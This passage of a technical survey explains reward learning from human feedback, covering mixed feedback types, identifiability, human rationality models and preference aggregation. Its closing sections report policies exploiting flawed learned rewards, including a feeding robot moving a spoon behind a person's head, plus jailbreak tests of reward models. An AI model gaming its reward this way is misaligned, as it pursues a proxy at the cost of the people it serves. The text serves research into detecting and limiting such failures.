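$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid R)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid R,\mathcal{C}_i)$$

Each piece of feedback $c_i$ has its own choice set $\mathcal{C}_i$, grounding and rationality coefficient, so a noisy demonstration can have less weight than a careful comparison.

Suppose the owner first chooses the video of the detour and later stops the robot as it heads for the rug. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the comparison is 2.7 times as probable under hypothesis A, in which the owner minds wheels on the rug, as under B, in which the owner doesn't. The stop is 6.2 times as probable under A. Together they are 16.9 times as probable under A, so a robot that started with equal belief in A and B gives A a probability of 0.94. If the robot instead treats the stop as a request for the detour,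 the stop is also only 2.7 times as probable under A, and the probability of A is 0.88.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the benefit of combining feedback types with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A designer's hand-written reward worked in two training scenes but left many reward functions possible, some of which produced bad movements in two new scenes. Adding one improved path and one comparison ruled these out, and every remaining reward function produced the right movement in all four scenes.

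Multiplication is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed. If the owner answers the same comparison five times, the formula puts the odds in favour of A at 148 to 1. But if the owner misread the video the first time and then repeated the answer from memory, the last four answers add nothing. An owner who pushes the robot and then explains the push by saying "keep off the rug" has given two pieces of feedback for the same reason. Demonstrations can depend on each other too, since a good teacher will use the second to show something the first left out.

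Different types of feedback can also conflict, because people don't always act the way they want a robot to act. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do in their own demonstrations. More demonstrations from the same people would only make the car more confident in the wrong driving style. Comparisons could correct this error, provided the car hasn't given the demonstrations too much weight.

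### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward, then choose comparisons to refine it. They prove that this order yields at least as much information as starting with the comparisons. The robot has no influence over what the person demonstrates, so a demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it. Asking for comparisons afterwards lets the robot target whatever the demonstrations left uncertain.

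The argument is straightforward for a single question. It is weaker for a series, because the robot picks the best next question each time, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge gives no guarantee about the series as a whole. The proof also assumes that people would give the same demonstrations before or after answering comparisons. But someone who has just watched the robot drive over the rug in a comparison might choose to demonstrate the detour.

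In two user studies with a robot arm, the method learned more efficiently than the alternatives, and people preferred it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) presented an earlier version. In numerical experiments, that version was much more efficient than using actively chosen comparisons alone.

In video games, demonstrations can help mainly by showing the agent where to go. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained an agent to imitate an expert and then trained a reward model on comparisons of clips of the agent's play. In the basic version, only the agent, not the reward model, learned from the demonstrations. The demonstrations helped because an agent that already plays reasonably well produces clips worth comparing.

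On nine Atari games, adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore, agents made no progress with comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons beat 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode of play, helped significantly.

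Either type of feedback could also make agents worse. In Enduro, the expert played rather badly, and agents did better without the demonstrations. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than plain imitation. The system could avoid the damage by also generating comparisons automatically, labelling clips of the expert as better than early clips of the agent. In most of these experiments, a program with access to the game's score supplied the labels, so the estimate of human time saved doesn't allow for human mistakes.

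### One reward model, or an average of several

Mehta and Losey avoid separate stages by turning all feedback into comparisons. They train the reward model to score each demonstration or correction higher than slightly altered copies of it, and each correction higher than the movement it replaced. Rankings are already comparisons. The method adds the losses for the three feedback types with equal weight and retrains the reward model after each new piece of feedback, so people can give the types in any order.

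They first tested it with simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry a cup. Each version received six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six pieces of any one type or three pieces each of any two types. Among the single types, corrections did better than demonstrations. The simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything, but they gave each correction in response to the robot's latest attempt.

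Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, with six pieces of feedback for each of four learning methods. On two tasks, the combined method had significantly lower regret than a method based on adversarial IRL and the method of Ibarz and colleagues. On the third, it also beat behavioural cloning. People thought the combined method had learned the task best, but they didn't find giving it feedback significantly easier.

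The methods in this study differed in their algorithms as well as their feedback, so the results don't isolate the benefit of mixing types. Six pieces of feedback is also far fewer than the Atari method was designed for. Waiting time may also have affected people's opinions, because teaching took about 10 minutes with the combined method and more than 15 with the two it beat on every task.

Researchers can also train a separate reward model for each type of feedback and average their outputs. When Metz and colleagues averaged all six of their models, the resulting agent matched the best single-feedback agent on a simulated cheetah. On a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single-feedback agent, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the models whose predictions seemed more certain didn't solve the problem.

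In an earlier trial on the cheetah, every pair of feedback types without corrections scored higher than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type, and including them lowered the score. Averaging reward models gives a bad one as much influence as a good one. Multiplying likelihoods avoids this if the rationality coefficients are right, because unreliable feedback then has little effect.

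### Asking for the most useful type

If the robot can ask for help, it should weigh how much it expects to learn against the effort the request involves. Suppose it assigns equal probability to A and B, and the owner's rationality coefficient is 1 for every feedback type. The table gives the expected information gain from three requests. The times are invented for illustration.

| Request | Expected information | Owner's time | Information per minute |
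|---|---|---|---|
| Compare videos of the two routes | 0.16 bits | 20 seconds | 0.48 bits |
| Drive the robot across the room | 0.16 bits | 40 seconds | 0.24 bits |
| Watch it drive over the rug and press stop if necessary | 0.05 bits | 10 seconds | 0.30 bits |

Pressing the stop button would change the robot's belief more than a comparison would, but the robot puts the probability of a press at only 11 percent. The demonstration has no advantage over the comparison because only one thing is unknown. If the robot also had to learn how much the owner cares about speed and about reaching the far side, a demonstration would give evidence about those too.

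Information per minute can be used to rank requests, but the robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from each question's expected information, and prove that the robot should stop when even the best question's result is negative. If the penalty for a comparison is 0.10 bits, the first one is worth asking. If the owner picks the detour, a second is expected to give 0.13 bits, so it is still worth asking. If the owner picks the detour again, a third is expected to give only 0.07 bits, so the robot should stop. Someone has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth.

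Jeon and colleagues tested a program that selected between demonstrations and comparisons in a set of grid worlds. It requested the type that it estimated would leave the smaller set of feasible rewards, using the average case for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons. Demonstrations were better early on, when the program had little information, and comparisons were better later. Using both led to lower regret than using demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than using comparisons alone. The test counted a demonstration and a comparison as requiring equal effort, which favours demonstrations if they take a person longer.

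In practice, how long each type of feedback takes depends on the task and the interface. Comparisons took people longer than ratings in the study by White and colleagues, and longer than typed remarks in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy also matters. In *Q-OIL*, people's corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions, so even a quick correction may not be worth requesting. The best type of feedback to request therefore depends partly on how reliable a particular person is with each type.

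A question that seems ideal for the robot to ask may also be impossible for a person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned that its owner wants to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better would halve that range if the owner could answer, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

### What the choice of type reveals

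When several types of feedback are available, the person's decision to use one of them is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice. They model it in two stages, in which the person first picks a type and then picks what to do with it:

$$P(\text{type }i\mid R)\propto\exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\mid\text{type }i]\big)$$

The expectation is the average return of the behaviour that would follow if the person used that type, and $\beta_0$ measures how carefully they choose between types.

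A single-stage version shows how much this can matter. When the owner could only stop the robot or leave it alone, a stop raised the robot's belief in A from 0.50 to 0.86. Suppose the owner could also have pushed the robot onto the detour, which returns 2 under both hypotheses. If the robot compares all three options, a stop raises its belief in A to only 0.72. An owner concerned only about the rug would usually have pushed the robot, so the stop makes other explanations more likely, such as a hazard on both routes.

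Jeon and colleagues tested the two-stage model in a simulated grid world where a person could either correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching off was the sensible choice, and a robot that took this into account became more certain that lava was bad. In another, a correction could avoid the lava, so the person's choice to correct the robot instead of switching it off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, robots that considered the option the person didn't choose learned more and had lower regret in new environments.

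The extra inference increased regret when the simulated person chose between feedback types at random, because robots that assumed a deliberate choice drew conclusions from noise. If the person chose with at least moderate care, misjudging how much care did little harm. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption of a deliberate choice for people who seem to choose badly.

People can also choose a type of feedback for reasons unrelated to the reward. A push may take too much effort, or the stop button may be closer. In Mehta and Losey's user study, two of the methods allowed people to correct part of a movement instead of demonstrating all of it. Everyone kept giving full demonstrations, because after the first two demonstrations the robot was still so far from doing the task that correcting it wasn't worthwhile. Their choice reflected how little the robot had learned rather than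 how they wanted it to carry the cup.

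## What feedback leaves undetermined, and what a wrong model of the person does

Some reward functions lead a person to give exactly the same feedback, so even unlimited data can't distinguish them. Others can be distinguished only if the robot has an accurate model of the mistakes its owner makes. If that model is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong reward function.

### Changes of reward that feedback can't reveal

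Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited feedback of each type. They assume that people behave exactly as the learning method expects and that, if people make mistakes, their rationality coefficient $\beta$ is known.

| Unlimited feedback | Changes of reward it can't reveal |
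|---|---|
| Faultless demonstrations in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy demonstrations in every state | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average |
| Faultless comparisons of complete trajectories | Multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, rewards in places the robot can't reach, and possibly more |
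| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | The same shaping, and rewards in places the robot can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of any length | Only the rewards for steps that can't happen |

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about their rewards than one who never does. If the detour's return is 1 higher than the return from driving over the rug, an owner with $\beta=1$ picks the detour 73 percent of the time. If every reward triples, that rises to 95 percent. A faultless owner picks the detour every time in both cases, so the robot learns which route is better but not by how much. The robot can infer the size of the difference from the owner's mistakes only if it already knows $\beta$.

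The result in the last row also depends on being able to compare pieces of different lengths, including a single step with no step at all. Most experiments use clips of equal length, which leaves more about the reward function undetermined.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy for the environment it learned in, because all the remaining rewards have the same best policy. But when outcomes are random, even faultless comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose the owner ranks the detour above driving over the rug, and driving over the rug above staying put. If the detour returns 2 and staying put returns 0, driving over the rug could return any value in between, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Now suppose somebody blocks the detour and opens a slippery passage with an even chance of returning 2 or 0, for an average of 1. The robot should use the passage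 if driving over the rug returns 0.5, and drive over the rug if that returns 1.5, but it can't tell from the ranking which value is correct.

### Why the ambiguity matters in a new environment

Rewards that agree in one environment can disagree in another. Suppose the robot slides onto the rug half the time when it drives along the edge. The true reward is −2 for landing on the rug and 0 for staying on the floor, so driving along the edge averages −1. A reward of +98 for landing on the rug and −100 for staying on the floor has the same average, so demonstrations in this environment can't rule it out.

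The owner then fits better tyres, and the robot slides only one time in ten. The true reward now averages −0.2, but the other reward averages −80.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that we can choose any averages wherever the transition probabilities have changed, and some reward that fits the old data will have them. The result applies to every method that learns from action values or from anything computed from them, including demonstrations. It requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, because a reward that depends only on the state and the action can't be shifted between outcomes in this way.

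Combining two types of feedback removes some ambiguity if each can detect changes in the reward function that the other can't. But most types miss similar changes within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments.

Larian and colleagues prove a related theorem for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The theorem concerns the differences in feature totals between every pair of possible trajectories in an environment. If a second environment contains a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

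The proof constructs such a reward. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, and let $u$ be a direction at right angles to every difference $\Delta$ in the first environment. Adding any multiple of $u$ to the weights then leaves every comparison there unchanged:

$$(w^*+\varepsilon u)\cdot\Delta=w^*\cdot\Delta$$

The second environment has a difference that isn't at right angles to $u$, so a large enough $\varepsilon$ reverses a ranking there.

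Suppose the robot learns in a room where a rug fills the doorway. It can stay put or cross the room, and every crossing includes two steps on the rug. An owner who values arrival at 5 and each rug step at −1 then gives the same feedback as an owner who values arrival at 3 and doesn't mind the rug, because a 4-step crossing returns 1 for both and a 6-step crossing returns 0. No amount of feedback from this room can show which owner the robot has. But the two owners want different routes in the original room, where the robot can go around the rug. The first prefers the 6-step detour (a return of 2, against 1 for driving over the rug), and the second prefers driving over the rug (1 against 0).

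Larian and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small grids that have the same two kinds of cell and the same true reward but different layouts. Every reward that fits all possible feedback from the first grid also fits the feedback from the second, but the reverse isn't true. A robot taught in the first, more informative grid can therefore work in both, while a robot taught only in the second may fail in the first. The researchers found similar differences across 200 random layouts.

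### Values or mistakes

All these results assume that the robot knows how its owner turns preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it doesn't. They call the mapping from a person's reward $R$ to their policy $\pi$ a planner, $p$, which includes all the person's biases and errors. The robot observes only the policy, and has to find a planner and a reward for which $p(R)=\pi$.

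Every reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that would produce that policy whatever the reward. Here are four explanations for why an owner always takes the detour.

| What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
|---|---|
| To arrive quickly, with no wheels on the rug | Chooses the best route |
| Nothing at all | Takes the detour regardless |
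| To perform exactly the actions they perform | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To drive on the rug for as long as possible and never arrive | Chooses the worst route |

Watching the owner in more rooms doesn't help, because each explanation extends to the new rooms. A robot that accepted the last explanation would drive in circles on the rug. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

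Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to reproduce it, by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
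2. The explanations in the second and third rows need only a few more lines of code than a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum.
3. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This extra detail probably makes the sensible explanation longer.
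4. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that what people consider rational varies between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions. The other steps depend on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a short description.

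Yet people constantly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs about what people tend to want and how well they plan. These beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, can't be learned from behaviour alone. A robot needs some too, and the choice formula already contains one. Researchers require $\beta$ to be positive because a person with $\beta=1$ and reward $R$ behaves exactly like a person with $\beta=-1$ and reward $-R$.

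A robot can also study people's mistakes on tasks where it knows what they are trying to do. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) told people which reward to pursue, estimated $\beta$ from their feedback, and used that estimate to infer other rewards. Separating values from mistakes this way still assumes that people plan for their own goals as they do for assigned ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a more flexible approach, in which a learned planner starts out as noisily rational and adapts to a person's systematic errors.

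Collecting several kinds of feedback can also help. An owner who steers the robot badly may drive it over the rug but still say "keep off the rug". However, speech is behaviour too, and a planner could make someone say the opposite of what they want. The robot learns from the conflict between the owner's words and steering only if it assumes that the words are more reliable.

### Misjudging how reliable people are

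Many methods set $\beta$ to 1 for every type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds with demonstrations, comparisons and stops. The robot learned worse rewards when people were much less reliable than its $\beta$ implied. Robots that first estimated $\beta$ from 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards did almost as well as robots given the true value.

Overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the owner minds wheels on the rug but clicks on the wrong video. A robot that began undecided lowers its belief that the owner minds to 0.27 with $\beta=1$, but to 0.00005 with $\beta=10$, because the probability of a mistaken click under the true reward shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows. If the owner makes no mistakes, the true reward explains the feedback at least as well as any other, however low $\beta$ is, so a low value mainly makes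 the robot slower to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low.

A single number, $\beta$, can't describe every kind of error. In the simulations, estimating $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the value of $\beta$ that best fitted their behaviour then changed from one reward to another. Even where estimating $\beta$ helped, robots that knew the exact bias often did much better.

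The right value also affects which question to ask. Demonstrations gave the robot the most information about the reward when people were highly reliable, but comparisons gave it more when people were unreliable, even if they were equally reliable at both. A careless demonstrator chooses among all possible routes, most of which may reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can limit the choice to two informative ones. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and then asking for comparisons can therefore be the wrong order for some people.

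Seven people then used a simulated robot with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating $\beta$ improved learning from their demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made no difference to learning from their comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose between the two types of feedback. Seven is a small sample, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that telling people what to want may not be practical elsewhere.

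### Misjudging what people could have done

The robot also needs the right choice set, and researchers don't always agree on what it contains. For a correction, Jeon and colleagues include the possible pushes, while Metz and colleagues include every trajectory the person could have produced by correcting the robot's. For a stop, Jeon and colleagues use two options, while Ghosal and colleagues use every moment at which the person could have stopped the robot.

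*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts in a flashy, expensive packet without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person meant. Suppose the owner wants to keep off the rug but steers so badly that they can manage only two drives, one with 3 of its 6 steps on the rug and one with 5 of its 8. They choose the first because it has fewer rug steps. The robot assumes that the owner could also have driven straight over the rug or taken the detour, and it leaves out the 8-step drive. The owner's choice has the most rug steps of the options the robot considers, so the robot infers that the owner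 likes driving on the rug.

Let hypothesis C be that the owner likes wheels on the rug and gains 1 for each rug step. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to A (the owner minds), B (the owner doesn't care) and C, and uses $\beta=1$.

| Options the robot considers | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two drives the owner can manage | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| The 6-step drive, the straight route and the detour | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
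| All four | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava. The median error made no difference to the robot's performance. The robot did worst when its list of the person's options included the best option, which the person didn't have, and left out others that the person did have. Average regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could do. A few very bad cases, including one with a regret of 24.7, account for much of the higher average.

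Errors in the choice set don't always do harm. If the person would have given the same feedback either way, leaving options out of the robot's list tends to make it overconfident, and adding options tends to make it underconfident. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects on regret cancel out on average if both errors are equally likely. They suggest giving the robot a longer list when in doubt. In the rug example, a longer list helps by lowering the belief in C from 0.66 to 0.48, but C is still the most likely hypothesis.

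### People who teach and people who merely act

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may behave differently from someone who is just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to use the grass or an equally good pavement, but a person who is teaching the robot will use the grass to show that it is allowed.

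The robot starts out undecided about whether grass is forbidden, then sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is merely acting, not teaching, its belief that grass is forbidden rises to 0.67. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain. When the teaching assumption is wrong, the robot has treated an ordinary walk as proof of a rule that may not exist.

Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to assume that people are merely acting. Let $U$ be how well the person and robot do together, and call the robots literal or teaching-minded according to what they assume about people:

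$$U(\text{teacher, literal})\ge U(\text{actor, literal})\ge U(\text{actor, teaching-minded})$$

A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an actor, because a teacher chooses actions that help the literal robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour would. A literal robot also does at least as well with an actor as a teaching-minded robot does, because it responds to an actor in the best possible way. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a teaching-minded robot with an actor. In theory, a teaching-minded robot with a teacher does best of all.

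The teaching-minded robot didn't do better with real people. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid to reach a goal. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or make them lose points. Some of them knew that another person would learn from their route, and that they would earn a bonus if that person did well. These teachers often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles. Even from the teachers' routes, the literal robot guessed the reward slightly more accurately than the teaching-minded one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

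Part of the explanation is that the model of teaching fit only 70 percent of the teachers better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulation, this mix of people lowered the teaching-minded robot's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the literal robot. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' actions better didn't help. Such a model can be better at predicting the details of a route but worse at telling one reward from another.

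### One reward model for people who disagree

Even a correct model of each person isn't enough when feedback comes from many people and the reward model's input doesn't identify who gave it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they received.

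They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. For $n$ options, the score of option $a$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\ne a}P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common.

Suppose five people share the house with the rug. Three don't mind wheels on it, and two lose 2 for each rug step. They always pick the option with the higher return.

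| | Over the rug | Around the rug | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for the three who don't mind | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Return for the two who mind | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average return | 1.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The detour wins, although three of the five people would rather drive over the rug. If people had compared only the two routes, driving over the rug would have won 60 percent to 40. The learned reward therefore depends on which options people compare as well as on what they want.

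People can also gain by giving false answers. If the three who don't mind the rug say they would rather stay put than take the detour, the detour's score falls to 0.4 and driving over the rug wins with 0.6.

In this house, the same option comes first by Borda count and by average return, but the two rankings can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admission, where 80 percent of users come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose hearing about the grant is worth 10 to each low-income student and −1 to everyone else. Mentioning it then has an average benefit of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$. If it were worth only 1 to low-income students, the average would be −0.6. The comparisons would be identical,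 because they record which answer each user prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, however much there is. The Borda and average-value rankings do agree if disagreements are random and follow the same pattern for every option.

Their remedy is to predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each option, and the predicted chance that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

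$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ here is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ is a sign that something hidden is affecting people's answers.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot comparisons, in which people judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The models weren't given the criterion used for each pair. From the text, one model could explain a 0.89 share of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two together, so the method detected the conflict between the criteria.

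They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of these prompts. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range, preferred the harmful one for 13 percent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks depended on using the low end, because the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32 percent of the prompts when it ranked answers by its average prediction.

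Some projects from 2026 discard contested pairs, as *Rewarding Creativity* does, or give less weight to answers that seem unreliable, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes. These approaches make sense when people disagree by mistake. They don't help a low-income student whose accurate answer is in the minority, and they may make that answer count for less. *PrivacyAlign* records the strength of each preference, which supplies some of the missing information about how much an answer matters, if people use the scale in the same way.

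## What happens when a policy is trained on the learned reward

A reward model can predict held-out feedback almost perfectly and still produce a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to feed a person with a spoon. They trained the reward model on 52,326 comparisons, which a program generated from the task's true reward. The model ranked 97.6 percent of new pairs correctly, but a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for one trained on the true reward.

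Nearly all the recorded attempts had approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of getting closer to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. Its behaviour scored an average of 277 under the learned reward, compared with 124 for the robot trained on the true reward, which shows that reinforcement learning had successfully optimised an incorrect reward.

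The test pairs came from the same mix of behaviour as the training pairs, so they couldn't reveal this error. The error mattered once policy training began, because a policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour nobody has labelled. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation itself changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

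### Low error and high regret

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret. For example, suppose the owner doesn't want wheels on the rug, and a reward model has learned from recordings of three routes.

| Route | Share of recorded drives | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the rug | 49.95% | 2 | 2 |
| Over the rug | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
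| Behind the sofa, breaking a lamp | 0.1% | −10 | 5 |

The model's prediction is off by 15 for one drive in a thousand, so its average error is only 0.015. It ranks 99.6 percent of pairs of different routes correctly. But a robot that maximises the predicted return breaks a lamp on every trip, with a regret of 12.

A smaller error would have prevented this. The model has to overrate the lamp route by at least 12 for it to beat the detour, and that adds 0.012 to the average error, so any average error below 0.012 rules it out. If only one recorded drive in 100,000 had broken a lamp, the error would have to be below 0.00012. For a given data distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But however low the error is, regret can still be high for some data distributions.

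### Measuring over-optimisation

Training changes a policy gradually, so the damage may not appear at first. Suppose the robot starts with the same mix of routes as the recordings, and training uses a penalty like InstructGPT's to discourage it from moving away from that mix. The best policy then gives each route a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$, where $\hat R$ is the predicted return and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

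| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Chance of breaking the lamp | Average predicted return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 41.6% | 3.18 | −3.06 |

As the penalty weakens, the predicted return keeps rising, but the true return rises slightly and then collapses, a pattern called over-optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a language model learns to favour a rare answer that has the highest learned reward but the lowest quality.

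In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against these learned rewards and scored the answers with the gold model.

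They measured how far each policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which differ between the two methods, describe the early gain and later loss in score. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the scores up to $n=60{,}000$.

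Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. If a learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, an answer with a learned score of $\hat x$ has an expected true score of

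$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the true score and $Z$ is the noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real, but a higher learned score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

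Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

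Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, the limit is 3.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 for a million, so a hundred times as much feedback raises it by only 37 percent. With 10,000 comparisons, training past a divergence of 5.3 can't raise the limit and adds to the risk of over-optimisation.

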